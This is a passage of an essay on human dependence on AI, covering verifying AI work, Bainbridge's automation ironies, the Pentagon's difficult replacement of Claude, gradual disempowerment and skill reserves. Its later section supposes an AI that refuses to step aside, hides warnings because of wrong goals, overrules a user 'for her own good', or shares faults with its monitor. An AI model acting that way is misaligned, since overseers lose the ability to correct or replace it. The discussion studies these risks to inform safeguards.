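Claude helped with the checking as well as the proof. In *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, Sutherland (2026) ran checks with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, and Breitner had started con-leche's abandoned forerunner by explaining to Claude what he wanted. The verdict came from running checkers. Relying on Claude's opinion of the proof would have been alarming, but a checker gives the same result whoever starts it, and dozens of people compiled the code themselves and obtained the same file to check.

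In mathematics, much of the evaluation can move into the system. People must still be able to state what they want proved and understand why the checkers deserve trust. The developer can get some of the same benefit if she can specify exactly what a program must do. For a diagnosis, a research paper or career advice, nobody knows how to write a complete specification, so the regress has to end in outcomes or in somebody's judgment.

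Organisations, like the hospital with its clinician, can at least measure how good that judgment is by planting known errors, as Margondai and colleagues recommend. The same test would work on an AI reviewer and would reveal some of the mistakes that two models share. But people can plant only the kinds of error they know about, so the test will leave out any kind that nobody outside the AI systems can still recognise.

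## Can people override or replace AI they depend on?

If the clinician notices that her AI's diagnosis is wrong, she still has to stop the treatment it recommended, and somebody has to work out the right treatment. If the AI is often wrong, the hospital may need to manage without it altogether. Spotting errors is much less useful to people who can't do these things.

### Taking over in an emergency

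A hospital can give its clinicians the right to overrule an AI by adding a sentence to its rules, but to use that right well, they need time, information about the case and enough skill to do something better. How much of these a person needs depends on what happens when the AI stops. A developer who dislikes what her AI assistant is writing can interrupt it, and the unfinished program will do no harm while she thinks, but a pilot who switches off a faulty autopilot has to fly the aeroplane immediately.

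*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) explains why people in the pilot's position often struggle. Most of its examples come from industrial plants where a computer ran the process and a human operator handled anything abnormal. Designers tended to automate because they considered operators unreliable, but they still left operators the tasks that the designers did not know how to automate, which often included emergencies.

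An experienced operator who has to change a tank's temperature makes few adjustments, and the temperature moves smoothly to its new level. A beginner overshoots in one direction and then the other. After years of watching a computer do the job, the experienced operator may perform like a beginner again. If the readings swing when he takes over, he can't easily tell whether the plant is failing or he has misjudged his last adjustment. He also takes over only when something has already gone wrong, so he needs more skill than on an ordinary day, despite having had less practice.

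An operator who takes over in an emergency also lacks information, because he has to act before he knows what the process is doing. Operators who ran a plant by hand would sometimes arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for it. A developer would have the same trouble if she had an hour to repair a long program that her AI assistant wrote and she had never read. Even if her skill had not faded, she would spend much of the hour finding out how the program worked.

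Calling a supervisor may not help, because the supervisor is probably out of practice too. Bainbridge also reports a concern that automated plants were relying on operators who had once run them by hand, and that later generations would not have those skills.

Flying has become much safer over the decades in which airlines automated their cockpits, and a technology that leads to one badly handled emergency may prevent ten others, so none of this shows that automation was a mistake. Bainbridge's argument gives reason to doubt that a human operator makes a system safe just by being there. She thinks a plant needs a reliable automatic response to failures that unfold within seconds. If engineers can't provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, she says they should not build the plant.

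### Another supplier, one's own model, or people

If an AI is wrong too often or is no longer available, people have to replace it. They can switch to another company's AI, run a model on their own machines, or do the work themselves. Which of these helps depends on what went wrong.

| Problem | Another supplier's AI | A model on one's own machines | Skilled people |
|---|---|---|---|
| The supplier changes or withdraws its AI | Helps | Helps | Help |
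| The internet connection fails | Does not help | Helps | Help |
| The power fails for days | Does not help | Helps if there is a generator | Help if they can work without computers |
| Many AI models share a fault | Does not help | Does not help | Help if they notice the fault |

In 2026, the United States Department of Defense decided to replace Anthropic's Claude, the first AI model approved to run on the military's classified networks. The department wanted the right to use Claude for all lawful purposes, but Anthropic refused to drop its restrictions on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. On 27 February, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth set a six-month deadline for removing Claude.

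Replacing Claude at the Pentagon proved difficult. A contractor estimated that certifying a replacement for an existing system could take 12 to 18 months, according to Military Times' *Hegseth wants Pentagon to dump Claude* (2026). Maven, a platform for intelligence analysis and targeting, used prompts and workflows that developers had built with Anthropic's programming tool, so the company behind Maven would have to rebuild parts of the platform. Some staff delayed the change, hoping the dispute would end. Others went back to searching large datasets by hand in Excel.

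Emil Michael, the department's technology chief, told reporters that it had moved about 90% of its classified work to other suppliers by September. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) also quotes him as saying that Maven had changed over months earlier. The BBC's sources described events differently in MyJoyOnline's *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*. They said Claude was part of Maven and still widely used shortly before the department announced, after the deadline, that it had stopped using it. Lauren Kahn, a former defence official, told the BBC that the delay showed "these things are not just plug and play". On either account, the department took more than six months to replace one model, despite having enormous resources and several rival suppliers.

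Michael thought that relying on a single model had been a mistake, whatever the merits of the dispute. The department has since signed contracts with OpenAI, Google and xAI, which makes it less dependent on any one company but no less dependent on AI. One official told Vincent that staff must run their work through AI at least once before bringing it into the official's office.

Several suppliers can also fail together. In *AI may blunt our thinking skills* (Frankel, 2025), Clark worries that people who extend their minds into online services become vulnerable if power cuts or cyberattacks make those services unavailable. The UnHerd essay raised much the same practical objection against him. Lauren Richmond, a psychologist interviewed for Frankel's article, points out that someone who writes a shopping list and leaves it at home is worse off than someone who had planned to remember what to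 buy.

If a cyberattack disables an AI service that all the developers in a city use, they all need help at the same time. Clark could repeat his old answer that brains also stop working for a while, as when people sleep. But the developers don't all fall asleep at once during the workday, and when one person's memory fails, a colleague can usually help.

A model that an organisation runs itself would keep working if the internet connection failed or the model's maker went bankrupt, and it would stay the same until the organisation changed it. But the organisation would need its own computers and specialists to look after them.

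Replacing AI with people requires enough people as well as enough skill. An official who pays for Claude at home told Vincent that 20 minutes of work with it achieved the same as four hours on government systems. People often misjudge how much time AI saves them, so the true difference may be smaller. But once an office has taken on as much work as its AI allows, it can't go back to slower methods without leaving a lot undone, however skilled its staff are.

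### A supplier's influence over its model

Running a copy of a model does not remove the influence of the company that trained it. American courts have recently considered how far a government may treat that influence as a security risk. In March 2026, after the dispute over restrictions, the government designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws, and Anthropic challenged both designations.

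On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold one of the Pentagon's designations of Anthropic as a supply chain risk. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* quotes Judge Gregory Katsas's finding that Anthropic was "willing and able to enforce contractual restrictions through model training". The department could therefore reasonably fear that a defence system supported by Claude might not do what the military expected. The government had by then dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the government version of Claude after deployment. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the majority found it enough that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory supply updates.

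The majority did not require hostile intent. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented because she thought Congress wrote the law to deal with threats such as sabotage by foreign adversaries. In her view, the law did not cover an American company that openly builds safety restrictions into its products.

A month earlier, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California had ruled against the government on the other designation. In the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Judge Rita Lin found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for criticising its views on AI. She described the restrictions on the military's use of Claude as purely contractual, because Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them and could not directly see how the department used the model. She also noted that the government had conceded that Anthropic's technology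 was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model. The department remained free to choose another supplier.

The California ruling did not cancel the designation that the appeals court upheld, because the cases concern different laws. The designation remains in force (National Law Review, *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation*). On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, with the request still undecided, Morse predicted that the court would probably grant it (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

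The appeals court judged whether the department had acted lawfully, not how much control Anthropic had. But part of the majority's reasoning would apply to almost any AI that its user did not train, including a model on the user's own machines. Keeping a copy protects people from later changes but also preserves whatever the makers trained into it. An organisation could avoid this by training a model from scratch, if it could afford to, but that model might still behave unexpectedly.

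The dispute also raises the question of whose self-government is at stake. Hegseth did not want a supplier to have a veto over the department, while Anthropic considered mass surveillance of Americans a threat to democratic values. A citizen could reasonably want the department to be able to replace any supplier and somebody to be able to stop the department. Making an agency independent of a company does not by itself give citizens more control over the agency.

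### When competition makes skill expensive

Whole societies may find it harder than a single organisation to keep the ability to work without AI. Kulveit and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that people could lose their influence over the economy, culture and government in many small steps, without any AI suddenly seizing power. These institutions have served people's interests partly because they depended on people's work and cooperation. A strike, for example, puts pressure on an employer only if the employer needs the strikers' labour.

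If this is right, people need more than unaided skill to keep their influence. A worker could stay as skilled as ever and still lose bargaining power because an AI does the same job more cheaply. Her skill would help if the AI failed, but it would not make her employer listen to her while the AI was working.

Competition could speed up the process. Kulveit and colleagues cite a 2023 paper by Critch and Russell, which describes institutions automating to operate faster. Automated companies then prefer to deal with other fully automated companies because those transactions are faster too. A company that insists on human review would be slower and would lose business partners.

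A company may also save money by letting skills go even when society as a whole loses by it. Suppose, with invented figures, that a bank would have to spend £1 million a year to keep enough staff able to work without AI. Each year there is a one-in-ten chance of a long AI failure, in which these staff would prevent a £20 million loss, so they save £2 million a year on average. But if customers would bear £14 million of that loss, the staff save the bank itself only £600,000 a year, and employing them leaves it £400,000 a year worse off. A public-spirited bank might employ them anyway, but its rivals could then offer cheaper loans.

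Ferdman (2025), in *AI deskilling is a structural problem*, looks at the same problem from the individual's side. Ferdman calls situations in which AI gets in the way of people developing their abilities "capacity-hostile environments". A junior lawyer whose firm expects ten contracts a day can't learn to draft them herself just by deciding to, because working without AI would make her miss her target. Similarly, the developer can write her own code one day a week only if her employer gives her the time.

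These pressures may not prevail. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of *Gradual Disempowerment* and similar accounts, points out that they assume AI will keep progressing without interruption. A long pause would give people time to adapt. Competition can also reward skill, since a bank whose staff could keep it open when the AI failed would attract customers from rivals that had to close. In the example, the bank would recover the cost of its staff if the customers it gained from each failure were worth at least £4 million.

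### Would a well-aligned AI keep people capable?

AI might solve this problem itself. A well-aligned AI, one that reliably serves people's interests, might detect that the developer's skill was fading before she did. It could warn her, retrain her and let her take over whenever she asked. This is the best reply to the fear of dependence, and parts of it are already plausible. For example, the mathematics tutor that gave hints instead of solutions largely avoided the harm that an unrestricted assistant seemed to cause.

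The reply works well for failures that don't involve the AI's own judgment. For example, an AI could foresee that a hospital will one day lose power, write a realistic drill, and tell the managers which clinicians most need practice. It might do this better than the managers could.

But the developer may not want to practise. If an aligned AI does what she wants, it will write the program without making her practise. If it makes her practise for her own good, it overrules her about how to spend her day, which conflicts with the aim of protecting her self-government. She could avoid both outcomes by deciding in advance, much as Perkins's married couple agreed when to discuss money. For example, she could tell the assistant to refuse to write code for her on Fridays. That would be her own choice, but she would have to see the need for it while she still cared about the skill.

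Companies may also have little reason to build such an assistant. In *Brainrot*, Chalkidis and Søgaard (2026) propose that AI should give feedback that strengthens its users' memory, attention and critical thinking, and that it should sometimes encourage them to disengage. They see no obvious economic incentive for companies to encourage disengagement, so they think regulation is necessary. They also searched the titles and abstracts of about 18,000 papers from leading AI conferences in 2025 and found none about deskilling, though a keyword search can miss relevant work.

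A more serious problem is that the AI giving the warning may itself be faulty. Bainbridge cites research showing that even highly motivated people can't watch for rare events for more than about half an hour, so plants need automatic alarms. She asks who notices when the alarm is not working. An AI that misjudges diagnoses may also misjudge how well the clinicians could manage without it, and an AI with the wrong goals might give no warning at all, so the warnings would be less reliable when people needed them most. A second AI could watch the first, but it might make the same mistakes.

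An AI that steps aside on request does not help much either if nobody has practised doing the work without it. The clinician would be like Bainbridge's operator, in charge of a difficult case with skills she had not used for years. Retraining her might take months, so the AI would have to begin the retraining long before anyone asked it to step aside.

If the AI did start restoring people's skills early, and people really could carry on without it, the counterargument would mostly no longer apply, because their ability to replace the AI would no longer depend on its good will. The case is harder if the AI would restore people's skills on request but has not yet done so. On Pettit's account, people who live by another agent's permission are not free, however kind the agent is, though it is debatable whether an AI counts as an agent in his sense.

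People who reject Pettit's account still have a practical problem. An AI that would step aside and an AI that would refuse may behave identically until somebody asks them to. People who can't do the work themselves will dare to test this only briefly and on unimportant tasks, and the AI's behaviour then may be a poor guide to what it would do when more was at stake.

A defender could point out that democracies already rely on the good will of their armies, most of which could overthrow the government. However, a coup needs many soldiers to cooperate, and some may refuse because they have their own opinions and families. Thousands of copies of one AI model would be much more likely to make the same choice. Using different models for different jobs would reduce this risk, unless they all had the same flaw.

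### Measures and their costs

Bainbridge suggests letting operators run the plant by hand for a short period in each shift, or having them practice on a simulator if managers consider that unrealistic. Operators may welcome the chance to run the plant themselves. She knew of one automated plant where managers had to be present at night, because otherwise the operators switched the process to manual.

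Rehearsing without AI on real work can make the results worse. In the earlier invented example, a clinician who had kept her skill scored 90 with AI and 70 alone. Working without AI one day in twenty would lower her average by a point, all of it from worse care for the patients she saw on those days. Simulated cases would spare the patients but take up paid time. They also can't include faults that nobody has thought of, so Bainbridge thinks training for extreme situations must teach general strategies rather than responses to particular failures.

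Lisanne Bainbridge's final irony in "Ironies of Automation" is that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training, because their operators get so little experience with real failures. That investment will be hard to justify to whoever controls the budget, since the less often an AI fails, the more the training will look like a waste of money.

Keeping a reserve of skilled people in practice would reduce output less than keeping everyone in practice. Suppose, again with invented figures, that ten radiologists in a city each read 100 scans a day with AI or 40 without it. If the AI fails and 150 of the day's 1,000 scans are urgent, four radiologists who have kept their skill can read 160 scans, including all the urgent ones. The other 840 have to wait, so a ten-day failure would create a backlog of 8,400. To stay in practice, each of the four might work without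 AI one day in ten. The city would then read an average of 24 fewer scans a day, or 2.4% of its capacity.

The city would have to decide how long the less urgent patients could safely wait, and it would need to replace members of the reserve as they retired. In a survey by the consultancy BCG, 53% of leaders cited slower development of junior talent as a problem when AI takes over analytical work. The survey measured opinions, not skill, but if the leaders are right, the experts in today's reserve will be hard to replace.

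Plans for changing suppliers also need testing. An organisation can keep a second supplier's AI approved and ready, store its instructions in a form both systems can use, and do some real work on the second system every few months. It will pay twice for approval and maintenance, and may have to avoid useful features that only one supplier offers. The Pentagon's order to remove Claude allowed exceptions only for critical activities for which "no viable alternative exists", according to CBS News' *Internal Pentagon memo orders military commanders to remove Anthropic AI technology*. An organisation would do better to list such activities before adopting an AI than after deciding to remove it.

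A regulator could require every bank to rehearse without AI and keep a reserve, so that no bank would lose business to domestic rivals by complying. The banks would probably pass some of the cost on to their customers, who would also benefit from these preparations when the AI failed. The rule would not bind foreign competitors unless their governments adopted it too, and if it were badly written, a bank could satisfy it with a rehearsal too easy to show whether the bank could work without AI.

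For some tasks, there may be no affordable way to deal with an AI failure. People might be unable to take over quickly enough, and a second AI might have the same faults as the first. If failure would also be catastrophic, Bainbridge's advice about dangerous plants seems right for AI too, and people should not hand over the task until they have a reliable way to deal with failure. Until then, they would go without whatever good the AI could have done.
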